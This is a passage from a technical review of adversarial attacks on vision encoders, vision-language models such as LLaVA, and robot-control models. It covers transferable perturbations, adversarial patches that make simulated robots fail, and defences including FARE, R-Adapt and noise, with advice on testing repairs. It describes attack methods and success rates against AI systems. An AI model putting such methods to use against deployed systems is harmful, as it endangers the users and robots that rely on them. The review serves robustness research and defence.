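| TeCoA | 61.3 | 44.7 | 53.9 | 9.4 | 101.4 | 105.4 |
| FARE | 47.6 | 63.6 | 53.9 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 102.8 |

Perturbations computed on plain CLIP severely degraded LLaVA with the same encoder but had no visible effect on LLaVA with TeCoA or FARE. (Some scores rose slightly, probably because the clean scores come from the full dataset and the attacked scores from 500 images.) The perturbations also barely affected mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, despite the larger budget. Identical weights clearly matter a great deal, and a weakness in CLIP does not automatically carry over to every model that processes images.

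Perturbations computed on the robust encoders transferred more widely. They harmed LLaVA with plain CLIP less than perturbations computed on plain CLIP did, but they harmed every other model in the table more. MiniGPT-4's score fell to less than a tenth of normal. Mei and colleagues do not establish a cause, but one plausible explanation is that a plain encoder reacts to faint patterns that barely affect other networks. Adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore many of those patterns, so an attack on it has to change features that other encoders use too. Publishing a robust encoder helps the systems that adopt it, but it may also give attackers a better tool against other systems.

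*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, from August 2026, extends the encoder attack to four more recent open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. The encoders make up 1.6 to 18 per cent of the models' weights. The attack used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 0.05 of the brightness range, or about 13/255. Another language model judged that the meaning of the description had changed in at least 93 per cent of cases for every model. The published results include no random-noise control, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation in how the models describe a picture.

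Making the systems give a particular wrong description was much harder than only making them fail. At the same budget, the targeted attack succeeded 41 per cent of the time against Granite-Vision, 26 per cent against FastVLM, 9 per cent against Qwen2.5-VL and 2 per cent against Phi-3.5-Vision.

The study attacked each model through its own encoder and left transfer between models to future work. It states that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL shares its encoder with the 3-billion version, but it did not test the larger model. If the two encoders share weights as well as a design, a perturbation computed on the smaller model would distort the larger model's vectors equally.

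The three studies attacked only open models, so their scores do not measure how far a public encoder's weakness spreads to closed commercial models, whose encoders outsiders usually cannot inspect.

### When a robust encoder guarantees a robust classifier

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a condition under which a classifier is as safe as its encoder allows. Their classifier consists of an encoder g and one linear layer, which has a weight vector Wⱼ for each class j and gives that class the score fⱼ = Wⱼ·g(x). If a perturbation shifts the encoder's output by Δg, the lead of the correct class y over class j changes by (W_y − Wⱼ)·Δg. That change is never larger than ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖ ‖Δg‖, so no other class can overtake y as long as, for every j,

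‖Δg‖ < (f_y − fⱼ) / ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖

To guarantee robustness within a budget, the inequality has to hold for the largest shift that any perturbation within the budget can cause.

A second theorem puts an upper bound on the average increase in the loss. The bound is the average of those largest shifts, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score, multiplied by a measure of the size of W and by the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The loss must have such a constant, as the usual classification loss does. Researchers can estimate the sensitivity score from unlabelled images before training a classifier.

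As with the earlier Lipschitz bounds, a classifier that fails the condition can still be robust, because the shift may point in a harmless direction. Nern and colleagues trained a linear layer to classify CIFAR-10 images using an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. The classifier withstood attack on 42.2 per cent of images, including all of the 13.4 per cent that met the condition.

An encoder can also lose its robustness on a new dataset without any change to its weights. An encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A linear classifier built on it classified 87 per cent of the clothing pictures correctly without an attack and none under attack. A developer therefore cannot rely on robustness measured on the encoder's original training dataset.

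The theorems do not cover LLaVA, because a language model is not a linear layer. Mei and colleagues proved a more modest result for the original LLaVA's connector, which is a single matrix. If σ is the smallest factor by which that matrix stretches a vector, a change of length Δ in the encoder's output changes the connector's output by at least σΔ. If σ is above zero, the connector cannot erase the change. But σ may be tiny, and a change in the connector's output need not change the model's answer. The proof also does not cover a Q-Former, which can discard information.

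### Does further training remove the weakness?

Many developers train a pre-trained encoder further for their own task. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the encoder's weights, while parameter-efficient methods freeze them and train a small addition. LoRA adds a small correction to the attention weights, and AdaptFormer adds small modules beside the feed-forward layers.

In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the three approaches on image classifiers. They started from transformers of the same size with three kinds of pre-training: AugReg (learning from labelled images), MAE (filling in missing parts of images) and DINO (learning from images without labels). They computed perturbations with a budget of 10/255 on the original model and applied them to versions fine-tuned on ten datasets. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

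| Pre-training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.44 | 95.78 | 95.15 |
| MAE | 94.77 | 95.57 | 94.90 |
| DINO | 88.13 | 94.32 | 95.90 |
| Average | 93.11 | 95.22 | 95.32 |

Even full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, left most of the weakness in place. Zheng and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient methods leave models more vulnerable because the frozen weights preserve the parent's features. These averages only weakly support that conclusion, since nearly all of the difference between those methods and full fine-tuning comes from DINO. About two thirds of DINO's difference comes from one dataset, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On SVHN, the attack succeeded 37 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning, 78 per cent with LoRA and 90 per cent with AdaptFormer. The success rate also counts wrong answers the model would have given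 without an attack, which makes a less accurate model look more vulnerable.

A separate test supports the conclusion better. Zheng and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on an adversarially pre-trained transformer. The two methods gave similar accuracy on clean images, but the attack's success rate was almost 10 points higher with LoRA.

The three pre-trained models in the same study all have 12 layers of the same design, but the layers that the attack could disturb most were the first three in the MAE model, the seventh to ninth in the DINO model and the last two in the AugReg model. Which layers were weakest therefore depended on how the model was trained. Kim and colleagues' finding that the middle layers are the most vulnerable may hold for the encoders they tested but not for vision transformers in general.

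When the parent is robust, further training can either destroy its robustness or improve on it. Nern and colleagues attacked the finished classifiers directly and compared a frozen encoder with a fully fine-tuned one:

| Parent's training data | New task | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2 | 40.0 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 38.4 |
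| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 63.5 |

The figures are robust accuracy in per cent. Fine-tuning lowered robust accuracy when the frozen encoder had a low sensitivity score on the new images and raised it when the score was high. Four cases from two encoders are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the parent model's robustness is a poor predictor of how robust the fine-tuned model will be.

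### Robot-control models

Errors in an encoder's output are more serious in robots, because they can cause wrong movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), most models that control robots from images and instructions use a pre-trained encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, which developers typically freeze or train only lightly.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked three such models in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks. They placed a patch covering about 5 per cent of the camera image and designed it to change the encoder's image vectors and how closely these match the instruction's vectors. The attack did not use the rest of the model. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot failed, averaged over the four sets of tasks.

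| Model | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

The random patch is an important control because any patch hides part of the scene. For OpenVLA, it accounts for more than a quarter of the increase in failures. The other two models have a second camera, on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this extra view may have helped them, even though it had its own patch.

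This experiment shows that a disturbance in the encoder can affect the robot's actions. It does not show that the weakness came from a public encoder, because Xu and colleagues computed each patch on the robot model's own encoder, after robot training. The patches tended to look like robot arms, and they suspect that the encoders had overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every training image. If so, much of the weakness arose during robot training. Computing the patch on the original public encoder and applying it to the robot model would help to settle whether the weakness was inherited.

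Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, found that the weakness persists across tasks. They computed seven kinds of adversarial patch using only one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks. With any of these patches in view, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 10 per cent of runs on each of the other three sets, and usually in none. OpenVLA is fine-tuned separately for each set, so the patches probably worked across models with different weights too.

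Their analysis of the encoder's vectors is consistent with the suspicion about robot arms. Some patches made the encoder respond as if a second robot were in the picture, while another weakened its response to the real one. Wang and colleagues expect other models fine-tuned from the same public robot model to share the weakness. If so, the public robot model and its training history may matter more for these attacks than the CLIP or SigLIP encoder it started from.

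## Choosing a repair and checking that it works

If much of the weakness comes from the encoder, it makes sense to start the repair there. Developers can also retrain the layers after it, change how attention works, or alter the image before the model processes it. These repairs take very different amounts of work. A blur filter needs no training, but a robust encoder may need adversarial training on a web-sized collection of images.

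### Robust encoders that stay close to CLIP

FARE, a method from 2024, trains a robust copy of CLIP's image encoder and uses the original encoder as its reference, so it needs no labels. For each image x, it searches for the perturbation that moves the copy's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean image. It then adjusts the copy's weights to reduce that distance. With φ for the copy and φ₀ for the frozen original, training minimises the average over all images of

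max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The allowed perturbations include no change at all (δ = 0), so keeping the maximum small also keeps the output for the clean image close to CLIP's. A developer can therefore replace CLIP with FARE in a finished LLaVA model without retraining anything else.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* argues that keeping the encoder tied to CLIP's original vectors, though convenient, limits how robust it can become. The paper recommends that developers instead choose the most robust encoder available and train LLaVA around it.

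### Encoders trained on perturbed image–text pairs

The study compared encoders with different kinds of adversarial training. ViT-B/16 was trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. The AdvXL encoders were trained in two stages. They first learned to match perturbed images from a web-scale collection with their captions, as CLIP does with clean images, and then learned to classify perturbed ImageNet photographs. The AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained only in the first stage.

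The table gives LLaVA's average scores on two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (accuracy in per cent), with 500 images from each. The attack had a budget of 8/255. It tried to push the model's output away from several correct answers for each image, then tried again with higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed.

| Encoder | Captions: clean, attacked | Questions: clean, attacked |
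|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34, 1.09 | 54.55, 0 |
| FARE | 87.56, 13.03 | 48.54, 14.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.33, 7.26 | 36.60, 10.12 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.71, 34.39 | 45.81, 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10, 41.57 | 51.86, 25.92 |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 28 points in captioning and 11.7 in question answering. It also beat FARE on clean images, where it scored only 3 to 4 points below ordinary CLIP.

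Most of this gain probably comes from the encoder, though retraining LLaVA, which FARE is designed to make unnecessary, could explain part of it. When the researchers fully fine-tuned the language model with each encoder and used a simpler attack at the same budget, the caption score on COCO was 46.7 with FARE and 75.6 with AdvXL-G.

The researchers conclude that the encoder must learn from perturbed images and text together, and that training on images alone transfers poorly. ViT-B/16 is weak evidence because it is also smaller and learned from far fewer images. A comparison of two encoders of the same size is more convincing: AdvXL-H, which had the extra ImageNet stage, scored 32.9 in captioning under attack, while AdvXLCLIP-H, which did not, scored about 44. Learning to classify photographs apparently removed information that captions need. The experiments don't separate the benefit of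 text from the benefit of more data, since none of the encoders learned from a web-sized collection of images without captions.

Training LLaVA around every candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also used a lighter preliminary test. They fitted a single matrix W to map each robust encoder's image vectors to ones that point in the same direction as CLIP's. They then used CLIP's text vectors to classify images altered within a perturbation budget of 1/255. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well, while encoders trained only on ImageNet did badly. Only three of the robust encoders tested were later built into a LLaVA model, so more evidence is needed that the test predicts the final result.

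The replacement also helped OpenFlamingo, which has the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but uses a different language model and fuses image and text through cross-attention. The published scores average clean and attacked performance, so they do not show how much of the improvement was in robustness.

### Adding a robust encoder to a fragile one

A developer who wants to keep CLIP's clean performance might run both encoders side by side and let the language model use whichever is more reliable. The same study tried this, again with full fine-tuning and the simpler attack at 8/255, and reported these caption scores on COCO:

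| Encoders | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 8.36 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.40 | 75.58 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.94 | 10.88 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.79 | 49.29 |

Adding a robust encoder does not repair a model that can still rely on a fragile one. With both AdvXL-G and CLIP, the model performed almost exactly as it did with CLIP alone, with and without an attack. AdvXL-G's vectors are enough for a score of 75.58 on their own, but the model had evidently learned to rely on CLIP's more detailed ones. Yang and colleagues tried to correct a similar preference for a fragile modality with vulnerability-aware training.

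### Adversarial training of the whole model

Developers could also keep CLIP and train the rest of the model to handle its distorted output. During LLaVA's second training stage, the researchers computed a new perturbation for each image, using three steps of projected gradient descent through the whole model with a budget of 4/255. They then updated the connector and the language model to answer correctly despite the perturbation, keeping the encoder frozen. The scores are again averages, and the stronger attack has a budget of 8/255.

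| Encoder | Training of LLaVA | Captions: clean, attacked | Questions: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Ordinary | 100.34, 1.09 | 54.55, 0 |
| CLIP | Adversarial | 54.83, below 1 | 36.55, below 1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Ordinary | 96.10, 41.57 | 51.86, 25.92 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Adversarial | 92.11, 43.47 | 49.44, 30.19 |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training nearly halved the caption score on clean images and did not make the model more robust. Even at the perturbation size used in training, 4/255, the caption score under the simpler attack was 3.3, compared with 9.6 after ordinary training. With the robust encoder, adversarial training raised scores under attack by 1.9 points in captioning and 4.3 in question answering, but lowered scores on clean images by 2 to 4 points.

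In these results, most of the weakness is in the encoder. Replacing it raised the caption score under attack by about 40 points, while retraining everything after it raised the score by less than 2. When CLIP's output is badly distorted, later layers may not have enough usable information to correct it. Retraining the fusion step worked much better in the three-input models of Yang and colleagues, where two clean inputs could make up for the perturbed one, but LLaVA has only one source of information about the image.

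However, the failure with CLIP may partly reflect unstable training, since the model's score on clean images also halved. Starting with a smaller perturbation budget or mixing clean and perturbed images might have helped. The results also do not rule out weaknesses in the later layers. Even the best model in the table loses more than half of its caption score under attack, and the experiment does not measure how much of that loss comes from the encoder, the connector or the language model.

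Training the robust encoder along with the rest lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 for ordinary training. A short round of adversarial training can evidently damage robustness that the encoder gained from much more data, so developers should keep a robust encoder frozen at this stage. Adversarial training in both of LLaVA's stages was not clearly better than in the second stage alone.

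Transfer tests also point to the encoder. The researchers computed perturbations through a complete LLaVA model with CLIP, using a budget of 8/255, and applied them to one with AdvXL-G. Both models use Vicuna. The perturbations reduced the first model's COCO caption score to 2 but left the second at 109.8, almost its clean score of 110.4. Sharing a language model did not make the attack transfer. (This does not prove that Vicuna is robust, because AdvXL-G may have removed the disturbance before it reached Vicuna.)

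Perturbations computed with FARE transferred to the CLIP model, lowering its score from 126.5 to 44.9, while those computed with AdvXL-H lowered it only to 111.8. Mei and colleagues had found that perturbations computed on robust encoders transfer widely, but those encoders were fine-tuned copies of CLIP. An encoder trained separately from CLIP may be less useful to attackers targeting the many systems that still use CLIP.

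### Changing only the shallow layers

Replacing a whole encoder would be unnecessary if only a few layers made it robust. *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, from March 2026, tested this by starting with ordinary CLIP and replacing its parts one after another with FARE's, from the input upwards. On Caltech256, a collection of labelled photographs, replacing the layer that turns patches into tokens raised CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0 to 55.0 per cent. Also replacing the first attention layer raised it to 80.7 per cent, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

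FARE's patch layer had become a mild blur filter, which weakens fine detail and strengthens broad shapes. FARE's first attention layer had come to produce nearly the same output for every image. The researchers compared this layer's output for a blank white image with its output for 500 ordinary photographs, and the average cosine similarity was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in CLIP.

On Flowers102, an unfamiliar dataset of flower photographs, both clean and robust accuracy fell as the researchers swapped in more of FARE's deeper layers. Those layers had apparently adapted too closely to ImageNet, the dataset FARE was trained on.

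The proposed repair, R-Adapt, therefore freezes all of CLIP's weights and makes two changes near the input. The first is a filter that multiplies the strength of each spatial frequency D in the image by exp(−D²/2D₀²), usually with D₀ = 40. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats 20 times across the width keeps 88 per cent of its strength, one that repeats 80 times keeps 14 per cent, and the finest possible pattern keeps 2 per cent.

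The second change mixes the output h of the first attention layer with a fixed table of numbers A, which the researchers call an anchor:

h′ = αA + βh

The anchor can come from CLIP's or FARE's response to a white image, or from training on 2,000 perturbed photographs. When it comes from FARE, α is 1.2 and β is 0, so the first attention layer gives the same output for every image. Information about the image then bypasses the layer through the residual connection. This version effectively removes an inherited attention layer, and clean accuracy falls by only about 5 points. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 16 image-classification datasets.

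| Encoder | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from CLIP | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5 | 55.6 |
| R-Adapt, trained anchor | 67.0 | 57.2 |

These robust accuracies are probably too high. The study does not state whether the attacks were computed through the modified encoders or through ordinary CLIP, and several results suggest ordinary CLIP. Under projected gradient descent, FARE's accuracy fell only from 54.5 per cent at 1/255 to 53.7 at 4/255, although quadrupling the budget should do much more damage. In LLaVA, attacks computed through the model at 4/255 cut the average caption score with FARE from 87.6 to 55.0. By contrast, Mei and colleagues found that perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP had no visible effect on LLaVA with FARE.

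The same doubt applies to the filter, which on its own raised accuracy on Caltech256 from 0 to 57.5 per cent. A fixed blur does not block gradients, so an attacker who accounts for it when computing the perturbation can use broad patterns that pass through almost unchanged.

If the attacks were not recomputed, the result of the layer-replacement experiment could also have another explanation. A perturbation fitted to CLIP's first layers may fail when those layers are replaced, even if the new ones are not robust. The sharp early rise would then show how specific the perturbation was to the original layers, rather than where FARE's robustness lies. The measurements of the first attention layer did not depend on an attack, so they remain good evidence that adversarial training changes the shallow layers substantially.

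R-Adapt also improved LLaVA's results against V-Attack, an earlier attack by members of the same team, at a budget of 16/255. The share of captions naming the right object rose from 21.3 to 85.3 per cent with an anchor trained at that budget, but only to 38.7 per cent with one trained at 4/255. Qwen3-VL, which has a different kind of encoder, improved from 28.7 to 76.7 per cent with an anchor trained at 4/255. The doubt about how the researchers computed the perturbations applies here too.

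### Why attackers and defenders may choose different layers

A defence in the shallow layers is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that attacks work best through the middle layers, because it can shrink a perturbation before it reaches them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perturbation begins at a relative size of 0.02, the first layers magnify it 5 times, and the middle layers magnify it another 6 times, to 0.6. An attack aimed at the middle layers exploits both gains. If a repair reduces the first gain from 5 to 0.5, the perturbation after the middle layers is only 0.06, although those layers are no more robust than before.

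The middle layers would still magnify whatever reached them, so the repair depends on how well the shallow layers resist an attacker who is trying to get past them. A suitable test would aim Kim and colleagues' attack at the middle-layer values and compute its gradient through the filter and the anchor.

### Penalising large attention matrices

Another approach reduces an attention layer's sensitivity during training. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, derived a local Lipschitz bound that depends on how far the query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector. They added a penalty on each matrix's largest singular value, σ, to the training objective:

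total loss = classification loss + λσ²

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Calculating σ exactly at every training step would be slow, so training uses an estimate from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. If the matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, a vector that starts with equal parts of both has them in a ratio of 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two. The vector soon points almost entirely in the direction of greatest stretch, which makes σ easy to measure.

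The penalty discourages large query and key weights, one of the conditions that make attention capture easy. In the earlier calculation, an attacked token's score rose in proportion to w², where w is the size of those weights, so halving w would reduce a rise of 14 to 3.5. Among 197 evenly matched tokens, the attacked token would then get about 14 per cent of the attention weight instead of nearly all of it. Real matches between tokens would also produce smaller differences in score, so too strong a penalty could blur useful attention.

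With ordinary training, the penalty raised accuracy by 8.96 points under FGSM, 3.49 under projected gradient descent and 2.36 under AutoAttack. With adversarial training, it beat the best alternative by 1.26 points under projected gradient descent and 0.50 under AutoAttack. The improvement shrinks as the attack gets stronger, so part of it may come from the penalty making gradients less useful to weak attacks. Clean accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on average.

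The bound offers no useful guarantee because it includes the factor N(N + 1) for N tokens, which is 39,006 for 197 tokens, before counting the size of the matrices or the input. Large singular values also did not predict which of Lovisotto and colleagues' models would resist capture. Hu and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The penalty works by changing the weights of attention layers, so it could not affect inherited layers that stay frozen in a multimodal model.

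### Subtracting attention from function words

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) repaired the fusion layers directly in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They noticed that removing function words, such as "the" and "her", from the text made attacks on ALBEF succeed less often. Removing verbs or adjectives did not help. They suspect that words with little meaning of their own are easy to associate with the wrong image.

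The method keeps the function words but subtracts part of their influence. It processes the sentence a second time with everything masked except the function words and a summary token, passes the result through the same cross-attention layer, and subtracts this output from the ordinary one. It does the subtraction twice, once with attention weights that sum to 1 across image tokens and once with weights that sum to 1 across words, and keeps the smaller number at each position. The main version of the method applies this to half the attention heads in the first one or two fusion layers, followed by ten rounds of fine-tuning.

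The table shows the percentage of attacks that made each of three models match an image with a chosen wrong text. The attacks had a budget of 4/255, and the figures are averages over both directions of retrieval on Flickr30k. The adapted attack leaves function words out of the attacker's calculation, so that it does not depend on what the defence subtracts.

| Model | Standard attack: before, after repair | Adapted attack: before, after repair |
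|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 16.0, 13.7 | 79.0, 73.4 |
| TCL | 79.7, 57.6 | 77.4, 82.0 |
| BLIP | 86.2, 22.3 | 71.4, 58.1 |

The repair reduced BLIP's failures by 64 points against the standard attack but by only 13 against the adapted attack. TCL became slightly more vulnerable. Testing the original models with only one attack can also be misleading, because ALBEF looked by far the most robust under the standard attack and the least robust under the adapted one.

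Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than 1 point, but "free robustness" overstates the benefit. For attacks that succeed by causing any wrong result, Tian and colleagues tested the method combined with FARE or TeCoA. With BLIP and FARE, it lowered the success rate of projected gradient descent at 4/255 from 90.4 to 90.0 per cent. Placement also matters, because subtracting in the other half of the heads, across all layers, made ALBEF easier to attack.

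Subtraction helps here, possibly because the function-word method uses the same query, key and value matrices for both outputs and a fixed list of 91 words. A perturbed image is therefore more likely to move both outputs the same way, in which case subtraction cancels part of the change. Differential attention also subtracts, but it learns its two tables separately, which may be why it appears fragile. This explanation is an inference, and measuring the angle between the two gradients would test it. TCL's result under the adapted attack suggests that cancellation is not guaranteed.

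The method also changes far less of the model than differential attention, which replaces ordinary attention throughout and is trained that way from the start. It has not yet been tested on models such as LLaVA, where image and text mix in the language model's self-attention.

### Adding random noise to the image

Developers who cannot retrain anything can alter the image instead. In the 2026 study of robust encoders in LLaVA, adding random noise to each image before it reached ordinary CLIP raised scores under attack from almost zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. Scores on unattacked images changed little.

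An adversarial perturbation depends on a precise combination of pixel changes, which noise disrupts. Adding noise raised the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for attacked and clean images, measured after the connector, from 0.53 to 0.71. In the model with a robust encoder and adversarial training, the similarity was already about 0.95, and noise barely changed it.

An attacker who expects the noise can average the loss over many noisy copies of the image and look for a perturbation that works on most of them. The defence still worked against this attack, but *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* states that noise does not protect against a fully adaptive white-box attacker and describes it as a practical defence against attackers who know less. Noise is a reasonable stopgap for a system whose encoder is public but whose image processing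 is secret, though that secrecy is hard to rely on for long.

Changing the text helped much less. Warning the model that the image might contain a perturbation, or placing random characters or sentences before the question, barely helped LLaVA with ordinary CLIP under the stronger attack. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* had reported benefits from such prompts, but under a weaker attack.

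### How to check a repair

The most important check is an attack adapted to the repaired model. Testers should compute every perturbation through the complete defended system, including filters, anchors and subtractions, and average over any random step. They should recompute the perturbations whenever they change a layer. Reusing perturbations from the original model only tests whether old attacks still work.

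The attack must also be strong enough to reveal differences between the candidate repairs. In LLaVA, a single 100-step attack at 8/255 left average question-answering accuracy at 25.9 per cent with FARE and 25.8 with AdvXL-H. A stronger attack reduced it to 14.2 per cent with FARE and 21.3 with AdvXL-H. Testers should add steps, restarts and alternative objectives until the scores stop falling.

Attention needs to be tested with attacks designed for it, because attacks that rely on ordinary gradients can miss its weaknesses. For a repaired vision encoder, these should include Lovisotto and colleagues' capture objective, aimed at several layers, and Kim and colleagues' attack on middle-layer values. In R-Adapt with FARE's anchor, the first attention layer cannot be captured because its output is constant, but later layers lack this protection. For a repaired fusion layer, testers can run the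 same capture test on the cross-attention scores, then restore either the clean attention weights or the clean values to find out which still carries the damage.

Testing a repair requires several perturbation budgets, from below the one used in training to well above it. Accuracy should fall steadily as the budget grows and eventually approach zero, since a large enough change can destroy any image. A nearly flat curve, like FARE's in the R-Adapt experiments, usually means something is wrong with the attack. Testing at only one budget can also miss the point at which a repair fails. In LLaVA, FARE partly resisted attacks at 4/255 that aimed for a particular false caption, but most such attacks succeeded at 8/255.

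Clean accuracy should be measured separately on several tasks, because an average can hide a serious loss on one of them. With FARE in place of CLIP, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 42.9 to 31.0 per cent, a much larger proportional drop than on most other questions. Its F1 score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, fell from 86.4 to 77.1. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the two scores were 39.0 per cent and 83.4.

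A repaired model should also be tested on natural variation, because it can resist tiny, carefully chosen changes and still do badly on ordinary images unlike those it trained on. Without any attack, FARE's average accuracy across the 16 classification datasets was 13.6 points lower than CLIP's, and TeCoA, which trains with category labels, was 20.2 points lower. Testers should therefore include unfamiliar subjects, poor light, blur and pictures from other cameras, and compare the repaired model with the original on each. If a system is rarely attacked, the repair could cause more errors on such images than it prevents.
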